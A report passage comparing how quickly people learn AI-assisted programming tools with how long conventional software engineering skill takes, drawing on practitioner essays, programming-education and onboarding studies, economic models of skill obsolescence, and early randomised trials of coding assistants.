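# How quickly people learn to program with AI, compared with learning software engineering

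## What is being learned, and what people disagree about

AI-assisted programming means producing software with a language model that suggests, writes or changes the code. People with little or no programming training now make working software this way. Becoming a competent software engineer has usually taken years of study and practice, so employers, teachers and programmers want to know how long it takes to become good with the AI tools, and how long that ability stays useful as the tools change. They disagree about both, partly because what people need to learn has changed several times since 2021.

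### The tools since 2021

Language models entered programming in 2021 as a better autocomplete, according to *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (Huang, Reyna and colleagues, 2025). The programmer types, the tool suggests the next few lines, and the programmer accepts them with a keystroke or keeps typing. The programmer has little to learn beyond reading suggestions quickly and rejecting the bad ones.

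Chat programs such as ChatGPT came next, at the end of 2022. The user describes the code in ordinary language, copies the answer into a file, runs it and pastes back any error message. In *Here's how I use LLMs to help me write code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that most of the skill is in managing the context, meaning all the text in the current conversation. In one request, he gave a function's name and inputs and listed the checks it had to perform. The model wrote the function in 15 seconds, and he estimated that writing it by hand would have taken him about 15 minutes.

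Editors such as Cursor and Windsurf then removed the need to copy and paste. They collect material from the open project, change the files directly and can run the result, while the user reads a list of added and removed lines (a "diff") and accepts or rejects it. A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps from one instruction. In early 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that runs from the command line, and its users may never open the code.

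Willison's article includes a full session with the agent. He wanted a web page showing the history of some small tools he had made. He told the agent what data to gather, had it fix web addresses it had cut short, then asked for the page and corrected its layout and order. This took about 17 minutes and cost 61 cents, and he did not look at the data-gathering script. To publish the page, the agent wrote a configuration file that worked, but Willison noticed two publishing jobs where he expected one. He guessed that an old default was still switched on, and found the setting himself after the documentation didn't help.

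Some users now run many agents at once. Steve Yegge, a veteran programmer, launched Gas Town, a system for coordinating them, on 1 January 2026. Three days later, in *The Future of Coding Agents*, he called it fast, powerful and "definitely sloppy". Users who do this spend their day dividing a project into tasks, assigning them to agents and deciding what to do with the results.

By late 2026 an agent often finishes a software task that would take a skilled person a day or more. Aslanyan (2026), in *The State of AI and Software Engineering*, writes that the cost of producing one more line of working code fell further and faster between 2024 and 2026 than at any earlier time in the discipline. Early in 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said on a podcast that by the end of the year "everyone codes" and the title of software engineer would start to go away (Fortune, 2026). Older ways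 of working continued as new ones arrived, though. Fowler (2025), in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, judged that the vast majority of use was still "fancy auto-complete", and complained that surveys of AI's effects ignored how people were using it.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined "vibe coding" in February 2025 for building software by describing it, accepting every change without reading it, and pasting error messages back until the program runs. He thought it tolerable for "throwaway weekend projects". People have since stretched the term to cover any programming with AI, but Willison objects to this and calls vibe coding "the less responsible subset" of AI-assisted programming. This report uses the term in the narrow sense of building software by describing it and testing its behaviour, without reading the code.

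### Three kinds of skill in one script

Suppose an accountant and a software engineer each ask an agent for a script that reconciles a company's ledger with its bank statement by matching the entries and listing any left unmatched.

The accountant can describe what a correct answer looks like. A cheque written on 30 June may be missing from the June statement simply because it didn't reach the bank until July. One deposit may pay three invoices. Bank charges often appear on the statement before anyone has entered them in the ledger. This knowledge of the problem the software is meant to solve is domain expertise, and if the accountant leaves it out of the request, the agent will guess.

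The engineer may forget all of that and worry instead about what happens when someone runs the script twice on the same file, or when the bank changes its date format. The engineer may also worry that the program stores money as binary fractions, in which 0.1 plus 0.2 does not exactly equal 0.3, so that two entries that should match do not. These worries come from engineering knowledge, the understanding of programming, design, testing and debugging that does not depend on any AI tool.

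Either of them may still lack tool skill, which is knowing how to get good results from a particular AI tool: what to delegate, how to instruct it, and when to stop it. A skilled user might give the agent last month's statement and the reconciliation a person has already finished, and tell it to keep working until the script reproduces that result. A skilled user also abandons a conversation that is going in circles and starts a new one, as Willison recommends.

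The accountant in this example is a novice at programming but an expert in accounting. An accountant who runs the script, finds the totals plausible and never looks at the code is vibe coding. Checking the totals will expose the missing bank charges, but it probably won't show that the script paired the wrong entries because two customers each paid 500 in the same week.

### Quick to learn and short-lived

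A learning curve shows how performance changes with practice. It has a starting level (how well a person does in the first hour), a slope (how much each further hour adds) and a plateau (the level at which more practice adds little). In everyday use, "a steep learning curve" means that something is hard to learn, although on a graph a steep slope means fast improvement. The programmers quoted below use the phrase in its everyday sense.

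Tool skill is quick to learn if people reach the plateau soon, and short-lived if it soon loses its value because the technology changed. That loss of value is called skill obsolescence, and it is distinct from forgetting. Neither property implies the other. A person can learn the menus of an editor in an afternoon and use them for ten years. Another can spend four hundred hours learning which mistakes a certain model makes, and lose most of the benefit when its successor makes different ones.

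The best time to start learning AI tools depends on both how long the skill takes to learn and how long it stays useful. If it is quick to learn, a late starter soon catches up, however long the skill lasts. If it is slow to learn but soon outdated, a late starter avoids months of practice that would have lost their value, and misses only the benefits of using the tool in the meantime. An early starter keeps a lead only if the skill is both slow to learn and lasting.

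### Four views of the skill

Some programmers see no reason to hurry to learn AI tools. In *I'm OK being left behind, thanks* (March 2026), the blogger Terence Eden recalled an acquaintance who urged him to buy cryptocurrency or "get left behind". Eden replied that he would wait until it was more useful, easier to use and utterly reliable. He said he had also waited to learn Git, the program most teams use to track changes to code, until it was stable and employers began to ask for it. One reader replied by asking which employers were not already asking for AI tools. Robert Kirby argues in *Funhouse mirror* (2026) that long experience with AI can even be a handicap, because veterans carry assumptions from weaker models, while newcomers try things that look silly to veterans and find that they work. Kirby wrote in February 2026 that a newcomer can get started with the models "pretty quickly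 just by talking to them", which had not been true six months earlier.

James Bennett, a web developer, made the most detailed case for waiting to learn AI tools in his April 2026 essay *Let's talk about LLMs*. If the tools bring only modest gains, a latecomer loses little and can learn them when an employer insists. If they one day multiply productivity by ten or more, that will take a breakthrough so different from present tools that many current ways of working become obsolete, leaving early users little advantage. The argument depends on the premise that steady improvement of the present kind cannot add up to a tenfold gain. Bennett takes this from Fred Brooks's essay *No Silver Bullet*, which separates the difficulty of deciding exactly what a program should do from the incidental labour of expressing it in code. Unless that labour takes up more than nine-tenths of the effort, removing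 it cannot yield a tenfold gain. Brooks elsewhere suggested setting aside five-sixths of a project's time for things other than coding. At that ratio, instant code would make the whole project only 1.2 times as fast. Someone who thinks that agents can also take over specifying, testing and debugging will reject Bennett's premise.

Willison disagrees about how easy the tools are. In March 2025 he wrote that using language models to write code is "difficult and unintuitive", and that anyone who calls it easy is misleading people, probably without meaning to. He prefers old and stable libraries, for example, because a model may not know about changes made after its training data ends. He also treats a bad first answer as a starting point, and says that people who give up there miss most of the benefit. He learned much of this by building 77 small web applications and six Python programs entirely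 through prompts, and he says his first prompts succeed more often the more he practises. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, published that July by METR, a research institute that tests AI systems, reported that 16 experienced developers had worked 19% slower with AI than without it. Commenting on the study, Willison (2025) offered a "personal theory" that getting a large benefit from these tools has "a much steeper learning curve than most people expect", and that the developers were still learning. Nate Rush, a co-author of the study, answered that some earlier studies had found gains among developers with no more experience of their tools, so the theory did not explain why this result was different. He did allow that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours of use, which the study could not test. On the Latent Space podcast,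 Yegge explained his "2000 Hour Rule" for building trust in AI coding tools, which amounts to about a year of full-time work.

Bennett thinks that enthusiasts cannot consistently say that good results take long practice and a sound knowledge of software design while also promising programming for everyone. If good results do take both, a person with neither will not get a dependable program by asking for one in plain English. Bennett's worst case is a program that seems to work but whose faults appear much later, such as a subtly wrong financial model that a business has come to rely on.

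Other people think that what the user already knew matters most. Huang and colleagues watched 13 professional developers work with agents and surveyed 99 more, all with at least three years' experience. Nine of the 13 were working within their own field, and all nine reviewed every change the agent made. Three others, working on unfamiliar ground, let the agent lead and did not necessarily read its code, but they watched its decisions closely, refusing for instance to let it install extra software. Survey respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time. They were recruited from people active in AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, so these are the habits of willing users, and the study did not test whether the habits produced better software. In *Agentic Skill Decay* (2026), the engineer Addy Osmani writes that good work with agents depends on understanding the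 problem well enough to define a good outcome and having the judgment to turn that into a plan someone can test.

Fisler, Krishnamurthi and Littman (2026), computer scientists at Brown University, reach a similar view in *Teaching Novice Computing and Programming in the Agentic AI Era*. They describe an agent as a "flaky compiler". An agent translates English, which is ambiguous, and may produce a different program each time from the same request, whereas a compiler preserves the meaning of the code it translates into machine instructions. They expect agents to let far more people write useful programs, and conclude that beginners now need to learn specification and testing from almost the first lesson. Universities have tended to leave both for later years.

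Kirby partly shares this view, since he thinks that agents magnify differences between users in their relationship with the subject and their ability to explain and manage. *Programming experience is no longer a moat* (2026), by a programmer with more than 15 years' experience, also partly shares it. It says that what a beginner must learn before becoming productive "has collapsed". Experts still start ahead, it argues, but by less, and their remaining lead comes from judgment and from understanding the users and their problem.

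The fourth view concerns how people will acquire that older knowledge in future. Osmani credits his own judgment to thousands of small episodes of debugging, reviewing other people's code and living with designs that turned out badly. An agent lets a junior engineer skip most of these and finish a task without learning anything from it. Dave Thomas, a programmer and author, argues in *Should People Learning to Code Use AI?* that the answer depends on the learner's purpose. Someone who wants a first version of an app can "vibe away", but someone who wants a career needs the basics, because a person who learns only to prompt won't be able to tell why problems appear later. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) provides some experimental support for this worry. In a randomised trial with 52 developers, AI help lowered comprehension scores, except among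 those who used it for explanations. In *The hard way has changed* (2026), the "moat" essayist is less sure that judgment has to be learned the old way, since capable agents have existed for less than ten years and nobody has yet had a career that began with them.

Settling these questions depends on study design, because three things can look like a learning curve. People may report a speed-up that timing them would not confirm. Those who get nothing from a tool may give it up, leaving only the people who succeeded with it in the data (a selection effect). A better model may also arrive halfway through the study and raise everyone's results. To tell these apart from learning, a study must measure the work itself, keep track of the people who drop out, and either hold the tool fixed or compare newcomers and veterans on the same version of it.

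## How long conventional programming skill takes to acquire

Judging whether AI tools are quick or slow to learn requires a figure for how long it takes to learn to program without them. Researchers have measured parts of this by testing students after a first course, timing professionals joining a new project, and comparing experts with beginners. Their results can be combined only roughly, because "able to program" means something different in each case.

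### The shape of a practice curve

In 1981 the psychologists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed a general law for how practice shortens the time a task takes, the power law of practice:

T = A + B × N^(−a)

T is the time taken on the Nth attempt, A is the fastest time that practice can ever reach, B is the excess over A on the first attempt, and a sets the rate of learning. In 2000 Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort argued that an exponential curve describes individual people better:

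T = A + B × e^(−r(N−1))

Here r sets the rate. The choice of curve matters most late in practice. Suppose that a routine script takes a programmer 100 minutes the first time and 60 minutes the tenth, and that no amount of practice will bring it below 20. By the tenth attempt, the programmer has saved half of the 80 minutes that practice can save. On the exponential curve, every nine further attempts halve the remaining 40, so the script takes 40 minutes on the 19th attempt and 30 on the 28th. On the power curve, that remainder halves only with each tenfold increase in attempts, so the script takes 40 minutes on the 100th attempt and 30 on the 1,000th. A programmer on the exponential curve is therefore close to a plateau after a few dozen attempts, while one on the power curve is still improving years later. Real timings scatter so much, however, that it would be hard to tell the two curves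 apart from the first ten attempts.

The early support for the power law came from averages. *Refining the Law of Practice* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2018) attributes it to pooling people whose individual curves were closer to exponential. Fast learners give the average its steep early drop and slow learners give it a long tail, so the average can look like a power law even if nobody in the group follows one. Both formulas also assume that improvement slows steadily from the first attempt, which isn't always true. In most of the kinds of task analysed in the paper, the best fit was an exponential with a delay at the start. Anyone who ended a study during such a delay would wrongly conclude that practice made no difference.

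These laws describe people repeating one kind of task, often one that lasts seconds. Programmers keep meeting new tasks, and a change of method can make their progress depart from the curve, as when someone who has always looked for bugs by reading the code learns to use a debugger. Neither formula accounts for tools that change while people are learning them, a case economists model separately. The formulas are therefore a guide to the shape of the learning curve, but estimating how many years it takes to learn programming requires studies of programmers.

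### After the first year

In the best-known test of beginning programmers, students scored an average of only 22.89 points out of 110. McCracken, Almstrum and colleagues (2001), in *A multi-national, multi-institutional study of assessment of programming skills*, tested 216 students at four universities after their first one or two programming courses. Each student had between 60 and 90 minutes to write a working calculator program. The version intended to be easiest handled sums in postfix notation, in which "3 4 +" means 3 + 4, and the hardest handled ordinary sums with brackets. The organisers thought a student finishing the first year could write the hardest version in about 90 minutes.

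Sixty of the 110 points were for handling test inputs correctly. In the classes whose instructors reported the parts of the mark separately, students averaged 1.6 of those 60. They did much better on style, averaging 4.6 out of 10, so many handed in tidy code that did not work. The scores fell into two groups, a large one near zero and a smaller one well above it, so few students scored near the average.

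The poor results were partly due to the test itself. Students at one university averaged 43 points, while those at the other three averaged between 9 and 14. There, the exercise was a compulsory examination, and the instructor had handed out a complete answer to a similar problem beforehand. McCracken and colleagues admitted that they had misjudged the difficulty, since even the "simplest" version was hard for anyone who had not yet learned about stacks, the data structure that suits postfix sums. Students mostly complained about lack of time, but the organisers concluded that the hardest part had been working out from the description what the program needed to do. The computer scientists at Brown University now want to teach a similar skill from almost the first lesson.

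In *On the Cognitive Development of the Novice Programmer*, Lister (2020) argues that beginners pass through stages and reason about code abstractly only when they reach the third. He thinks traditional courses fail because they assume students start at that stage.

*Empirical Evaluation of the Effects of Experience on Code Quality*, by Dieste, Aranda and colleagues, summarises a 1983 experiment in which Soloway, Bonar and Ehrlich asked students at three levels to solve a short problem involving loops. Accuracy was 19% among students three-quarters of the way through a first semester, 49% among those two-thirds of the way through a second course, and 83% among third- and fourth-year students in advanced classes. Each level was a different group of students, and some of the weakest had presumably given up computing before the third year, so the rise from 19% to 83% probably overstates how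 much individual students improved.

Two three-credit courses take about 270 hours if students do two hours of homework per hour of class, as American universities assume. On the 1983 figures, roughly half of students could write a short program correctly after about that much work. McCracken's calculator programs were harder, and most students could not write one.

### The ten-year figure

Leon Winslow began his 1996 review, *Programming Pedagogy*, by asking whether a four-year degree can turn novices into experts. Writers on programming education have cited him for the view that a novice takes about ten years to become an expert, and some have called this generally agreed.

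The number matches a general rule about expertise. Researchers who studied chess players in the 1970s explained skill as a large store of familiar patterns that lets an expert see at once how to respond to a position. In 1993 Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, who studied musicians, estimated that building such a store takes around ten years or 10,000 hours. Dieste and colleagues add that this was never a fixed number and depends on the field and the kind of instruction. The two figures also differ for a full-time programmer, who works about 2,000 hours a year and would reach 10,000 hours in five years if every hour at work counted as practice.

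A 1981 experiment by McKeithen and others provided evidence that programmers learn to recognise patterns in code. People studied a 31-line program for two minutes and then wrote down what they remembered. Experts recalled about three times as many lines as novices. When the experimenters scrambled the order of the lines, the experts lost most of their advantage, so they had been recognising familiar structures and did not simply have better memories.

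Those experts had about 2,000 hours of general programming experience. In a 1985 experiment by Wiedenbeck, experts with 11,000 hours and novices with 200 spotted syntax errors and identified what simple pieces of code did. The experts were about 25% faster and made 40% fewer errors. That is a modest gain for 55 times as much practice, although such basic tasks do not test design or most of what employers value in a senior engineer. None of these studies measured how long anyone took to get from a first lesson to expertise. Ten years is a reasonable convention, but the time varies widely.

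### Joining a new project

Researchers have better data on people who can already program, because companies record every change to their code. In *Developer Fluency* (2010), Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus used these records to follow developers after they joined a project. The number of tasks each developer completed per month levelled off within a few months in three small and medium-sized projects, but took up to 12 months in a large one.

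The plateau disappeared when they adjusted for task difficulty. By that measure, productivity kept rising throughout the three years they observed. Developers also moved steadily towards more central tasks, meaning those that mattered more to customers, affected more of the system, involved more of the team or had more influence on later work. Zhou and Mockus (2014), in *Mining Micro-practices from Operational Data*, later summarised the finding as developers needing three years to become fluent at the central tasks of a big project. Three years is better read as a minimum, since developers were still improving when the measurement stopped.

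Microsoft's records show the same order of events. In *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues studied eight product groups with several thousand developers. They measured how long new hires took to get a first change accepted, and then how long they took to match the median output of existing staff. For confidentiality, the paper gives durations only as percentages of the longest one. New hires matched their colleagues in the number of changes after 32–45% of that time and in lines changed after 45–81%. The number of files changed took longest, at 68–100%, and changing many files requires knowing how the parts of a system fit together.

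Previous jobs did not shorten the process. Middle- and senior-level hires took about 20% longer than entry-level ones to make their first change, and about 22% longer to match colleagues in the number of files changed. They may have received harder work, which the measures did not adjust for. Still, the result suggests that much of what a new hire has to learn is the particular codebase, which is domain expertise that does not transfer between employers. Of the 411 recent hires who answered a survey, 267 said that poor documentation had delayed their first change. New hires also said they lost time getting access permissions and setting up their machines.

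Counts of changes are a crude measure, as Zhou and Mockus warn. Some developers save their work to the shared code repository only after full testing, while others save it in small steps, so equal counts can reflect very different amounts of work.

### What the occupation requires

The US Department of Labor's O*NET database sorts occupations into five levels by the preparation they need. EBSCO's careers site for Montana lists software developers at level four, "considerable preparation needed". Most occupations at this level require a four-year degree, and workers usually also need several years of experience or training, according to the level's description on TUCareers, another careers site.

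The description also includes a score of 7 to 8 for "specific vocational preparation", the time a typical worker needs to reach average performance in the job. A score of 7 means more than two and up to four years. The department conventionally counts a four-year bachelor's degree as only two years of preparation, because much of the degree is general education. A worker can therefore meet the requirement with a four-year degree and up to two years of work, or four to six years in total.

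This describes people who hold the job and does not establish the minimum time needed to learn it. A developer of payroll software may never again need the calculus or compiler theory from a degree. A degree also leaves out some of what the job requires, and Rastogi and colleagues note that graduates often arrive unprepared for old code, complicated development processes and tight deadlines. A course designed around one job could be much shorter, though its graduates might find it harder to move to another job.

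### Whether years of experience predict performance

All these figures measure skill in years, which are a poor measure of it. Dieste and colleagues ran ten quasi-experiments (experience can't be assigned at random) with 115 programmers at four companies and three universities. The participants worked on two set problems in small steps, writing tests after each piece of code, and the researchers scored the quality of the result and how much each person completed. Years of programming in industry had no detectable effect on either score. Programming experience gained at university tended to help, and so did familiarity with the testing framework and the code editor.

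The paper suggests that university work resembles deliberate practice (tasks chosen to improve performance), whereas people in jobs mostly repeat what they can already do. This fits a practice curve that flattens early, and a 1979 experiment by Sheppard and others in which professional programmers' years of experience did not correlate with how well they understood or modified programs.

Experience may matter more than these results show, because short, self-contained exercises give a veteran no chance to use knowledge of a codebase, its customers or its past failures. In *Developer Fluency*, people went on improving in those areas for years. A sample of 115 people spread over ten groups could also miss a moderate effect. But a count of years shows how long people have typically taken, which may be much longer than they needed. The editor and testing results also show that conventional programmers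 had to learn to use their tools, and that this skill affected their scores.

### Matching the levels

Comparisons with AI-assisted programming have to use the same level of competence on both sides. Someone who gets a small working app from an agent in a weekend has produced a first piece of useful work, and should be compared with a student who needed a year or two to write a small program unaided. Comparing that weekend with the ten years it takes to become an expert would greatly exaggerate the time saved. A professional who needs months to get good results from agents on a large codebase is doing something closer to joining a new project, and should be compared with new hires, who have always needed months.

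The table gives separate times for reaching first useful work, independent work and expertise, both for complete beginners and for people who can already program. The times for existing programmers come mostly from observing people as they learned. The times for beginners combine test scores, job requirements and convention, and are much less certain.

| Level | What the person can do | Starting from no programming | Already a programmer, new to the project |
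|---|---|---|---|
| First useful work | Write a small working program, or make one accepted change to an existing system | One to two years of part-time study; about half of students managed a short program after roughly 270 hours | Weeks to months |
| Independent work | Finish ordinary tasks unsupervised, at about the rate of colleagues | Four to six years including a degree; possibly much less with training for one job | A few months, or up to a year on a large project |
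| Expertise | Handle the hardest and most central tasks | About ten years by convention; the "experts" in experiments had from about 2,000 to 11,000 hours | At least three years on a large project |

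## Economic models of learning a tool that keeps changing

Practice curves describe people getting better at a task that stays the same. Economists have studied what happens when the task changes, because employers keep replacing machines and methods, and each replacement makes some of what workers know useless. Most of their models are decades older than AI coding tools, but they address the same question of when starting early is worthwhile.

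### Losing expertise by switching

*Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models someone who starts using a technology without knowing exactly how best to run it. The person learns a little more from each use, so output rises. But every technology has a limit, and to keep improving, the person must eventually switch to a better one. Switching destroys part of the person's expertise, and a bigger leap in technology destroys more of it.

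Beginners can therefore overtake experts. Suppose that a veteran produces 95 units of work a week with an old tool that can yield at most 100, while a less practised colleague produces 40. A new tool can yield up to 150, but anyone switching to it starts at about 60. The colleague gains 20 units a week by switching immediately. The veteran would lose 35 at first, and may delay switching for so long that the colleague ends up far ahead. In the model, some people are so skilled with one technology that they never switch.

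Robert Kirby similarly thinks that long experience with AI can be a handicap, but his veterans misjudge the new AI models, while the people in the economic model know what they would lose by switching. James Bennett's case for waiting also fits the economic model, since it depends on a large leap. Users of AI tools have less choice than the people in the economic model, because a provider can replace the AI model behind an assistant. Its users then lose some expertise but cannot get stuck on the old version.

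Practice with a technology can still matter even if the gains from it are limited. In an earlier paper, *A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves*, Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) wrote that experience with a single process probably brings bounded gains, but that in some activities those gains have been huge.

*Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology* (Chari and Hopenhayn, 1991) extends the idea to a whole workforce. Each generation of technology, or "vintage", needs its own skills, which people learn when young and use later. Use of a technology usually peaks some time after it appears, partly because people skilled in older vintages still have reason to use them. When technology changes faster, skilled workers move towards newer vintages. *Vintage human capital and learning curves* (Kredler, 2014) finds in a related model that experience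 always raises pay, but by less as the technology ages.

### A worked example

A simple equation shows how learning and obsolescence combine. The example is illustrative, and its numbers are assumptions, not measurements. Let k be a person's skill, from 0 for a newcomer to 1 for complete mastery of the current tools:

dk/dt = (1 − k)/T − d × k

The first term is learning, which slows as the person approaches mastery. T is the time a newcomer would take to cover about 63% of the distance to mastery if the tools never changed. The second term is obsolescence, where d is the share of existing skill that loses its value each month. If someone keeps practising, their skill levels off where the two terms balance, at 1/(1 + d × T).

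The same equation applies to newcomers and veterans, and subtracting the newcomer's equation from the veteran's shows that the skill gap between them shrinks at the rate 1/T + d. Obsolescence helps the newcomer catch up because the veteran has more skill to lose. If a twelfth of each person's skill becomes useless in a month, a veteran at 0.84 loses 0.07 and a newcomer at 0.12 loses 0.01.

| Type of skill | T | d per month | Plateau | Time for the gap to halve | Gap left after three months |
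|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to learn, soon outdated | 2 months | 1/12 | 0.86 | 1.2 months | 17% |
| Quick to learn, lasting | 2 months | 1/120 | 0.98 | 1.4 months | 22% |
| Slow to learn, soon outdated | 36 months | 1/12 | 0.25 | 6 months | 72% |
| Slow to learn, lasting | 36 months | 1/120 | 0.77 | 19 months | 90% |

If tool skill takes two months to learn and loses a twelfth of its value each month, a newcomer removes most of a veteran's lead in three months. If engineering knowledge takes 36 months to learn and loses only 1/120 of its value each month, three months of study barely reduces the lead. When a skill is slow to learn but soon outdated, even constant practice leaves people at a quarter of mastery, so veterans never build a large lead.

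Steve Yegge's 2,000 hours would make T about 12 months. With d at 1/12, the gap would halve in about four months, so an early lead would soon shrink even though the tools were hard to learn.

A newcomer still produces less than the veteran while catching up. If output is proportional to skill, the total shortfall equals about a month and a half of work at full mastery in the first row of the table, and about 21 months in the last.

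### Changing skills in technical careers

Programmers' skills were going out of date long before AI tools arrived. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared about 22.7 million American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it appeared at least 1,000 times in 2019 and either had not existed in 2007 or had become 20 times as frequent. In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs asked for at least one new skill, compared with less than 20% in fields such as education and law. About 16% of the computer and mathematical advertisements from 2007 had listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash.

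Employers asked for new skills in about 41% of advertisements for computing and engineering jobs, both at entry level and for jobs requiring 12 or more years of experience. In other occupations, the share fell from 29% for entry-level jobs to 24% for those requiring at least four years.

Deming and Noray express earnings in year t of a career as learning multiplied by what survives obsolescence:

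Earnings = w × (H + (t − 1) × a) × (1 − Δ)^(t−1)

Here w is the career's rate of pay, H is what the worker learned in education, a is how much the worker learns each year, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. When Δ is high, pay rises more slowly with experience, because workers keep having to learn new tasks from scratch.

The earnings data fit this prediction. Graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers, but only 33% more by age 50. The decline came from working in technical jobs rather than from having a technical degree. For graduates of other subjects who worked in technical jobs, the premium fell from nearly 40% to 20% within a decade, while it grew for computer science and engineering graduates who worked in non-technical jobs. During the rapid changes of the mid-1980s, technical workers aged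 23 to 26 had a premium of 24% relative to older ones, compared with almost none in the mid-1970s.

In these results, an early advantage shrinks over decades rather than disappearing within months. The evidence is also indirect, because pay depends on much besides skill. The surveys behind the 45% and 33% figures compared people of different ages and did not follow the same people through their careers. The 16% figure counts advertisements that mentioned an obsolete skill, so it does not give a value for d.

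Tool skill and engineering knowledge need separate values of d, because a programmer's ability to learn new technologies can keep its value after knowledge of a particular tool has lost it. Deming and Noray cite a 2019 study by Horton and Tambe of what happened to Flash programmers after Apple announced that it would no longer support Flash. Demand for the skill collapsed, but the programmers' wages did not suffer, because they quickly picked up other technical skills.

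### When an early lead can last

The worked example assumes that everyone has the same ceiling. A new release that doubled the ceiling for everyone would not preserve the veteran's lead, because both people would have the same new material to learn and the gap would shrink as fast as before. The lead lasts longer if existing skill increases how much a person can gain from the next tool. For example, someone who already knows how to divide a project among several agents may gain a lot when agents can work unsupervised for longer, while a newcomer still gives them one small job at a time.

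Replacing the 1 in the equation with 1 + b × k makes the ceiling rise with skill. The gap then shrinks at the rate (1 − b)/T + d. With T at two months, d at 1/12 and b at 0.8, the gap takes 3.8 months to halve, compared with 1.2 months when the ceiling doesn't rise with skill. With the same T and d, the gap grows if b is above about 1.17, for as long as the ceiling keeps rising this way.

The example also treats tool skill as if it were useful by itself. Suppose instead that tool skill and engineering knowledge are complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable, and that output is one multiplied by the other. An engineer has engineering knowledge of 1 and a novice has 0.2. Once both reach the tool-skill plateau of 0.86, the engineer produces 0.86 and the novice 0.17. The novice can close this gap only by learning engineering, which takes years. An equally good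 engineer who starts using the tools later can catch up with the first within months, so the lasting advantage comes from knowing engineering rather than from adopting AI early.

Now suppose the tool is a substitute, and supplies a share s of whatever engineering knowledge the user lacks. If the user's own knowledge is E, output is E + s × (1 − E). With s at 0.5, a novice with E = 0.2 produces 0.6 and an engineer with E = 1 produces 1. With s at 0.9, the novice produces 0.92 and the engineer still produces 1, so each improvement in the tool reduces the value of the engineer's training.

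Most jobs contain both easy and hard tasks. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes. In their model, a worker must be able to do every task that isn't automated, so the hardest remaining task determines who can do the job. Automating the easy tasks leaves a job that requires more expertise, so it pays better but fewer people can do it. Automating the hard tasks lets in less expert workers and lowers pay.

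Their main example compares two kinds of American clerk. Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, whose remaining work involved more problem-solving. Between 1980 and 2018, their average real wage rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost some of their more expert tasks and kept the counting and stocking. Their wage fell from $14.30 to $12.43, and their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million.

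Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They rated tasks as more expert when the official descriptions used rarer and more specialised words. A one-standard-deviation increase in the expertise of an occupation's tasks predicted about 18% higher wages. An increase of a tenth of a standard deviation predicted about 5% lower employment if the number of tasks stayed the same. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment could also fall because more productive workers had met all the demand for their output, which may explain part of the drop.

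If AI writes the routine code and leaves people to design systems and find subtle faults, programming will change as accounting clerks' work did. Entering the profession will still take years, even if the tools take only weeks to learn. If AI also handles design and debugging, and people only have to describe what they want and check the result, many more people will qualify and pay will probably fall. Both can happen at once, because the tasks left for people are very different for a script one person uses than for a bank's payment system.

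The model fits programming imperfectly because it places all expertise on one scale, where a more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can. In the reconciliation example, the accountant and the engineer each know things the other does not. An agent that did most of the engineering could make the accountant's domain expertise more valuable and the engineer's training less valuable.

### Measurements that would separate these cases

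A study that followed newcomers and veterans using the same version of a tool would show how fast the gap between them closes. That rate gives only the sum of 1/T and d, where T is the time the skill takes to learn and d is the share of its value lost each month. A gap that halves in about six months could mean that the skill takes three years to learn and loses a twelfth of its value each month, or that it takes nine months to learn and never goes out of date.

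Researchers could measure d separately by recruiting experienced users who had stopped for six months and randomly assigning them to the version they knew or the current one. Poorer results on the familiar version than before they stopped would be due to forgetting. If their lead over newcomers was smaller on the current version than on the old one, the difference would be due to obsolescence. The comparison with newcomers is needed because a better model may raise everyone's results and hide the loss.

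Researchers could test whether skill raises the ceiling on performance by tracking veterans and newcomers in the months after a major release. If the effect is strong enough, veterans' lead over newcomers will grow as both learn the new version. The researchers would have to keep testing people who gave up the tool, because otherwise a selection effect could also make the lead grow.

To test whether tool skill and engineering knowledge are complements, researchers must train some people in tool skill, chosen at random from groups with little and much engineering knowledge. If output is the product of the two, raising tool skill from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles everyone's output, but adds 0.4 for the engineer and only 0.08 for the novice. Researchers who reported only percentage gains would find the same benefit in both groups and might wrongly conclude that engineering knowledge made no difference.

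Testing whether AI substitutes for engineering knowledge requires varying the tool itself, for example by randomly assigning people to a weaker or stronger model. If novices come closer to engineers with the stronger model, that model is supplying knowledge they lack. The tasks must be hard enough that engineers can do better than novices, and the scoring must count faults that a user would not notice at first. Otherwise, a reconciliation script that matches payments to the wrong customers would get the same score as one that works.

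## Randomised trials with working developers

In a randomised trial, chance decides who works with AI, or which tasks they do with it, so people who like AI or are good with it can't choose whether to use it. To measure learning in the same way, researchers would also have to assign practice at random, which none of the trials below did. They compared people who already had more practice with people who had less, and those groups may have differed in other ways.

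### The autocomplete trials

In the first well-known trial, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023) asked developers to write a very basic web server in JavaScript, with or without the autocomplete tool GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot finished in 56% less time. METR later pointed out that the developers could see the tests their server had to pass, and that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. The trial also ended after one task, so it cannot show how much developers would have improved with practice.

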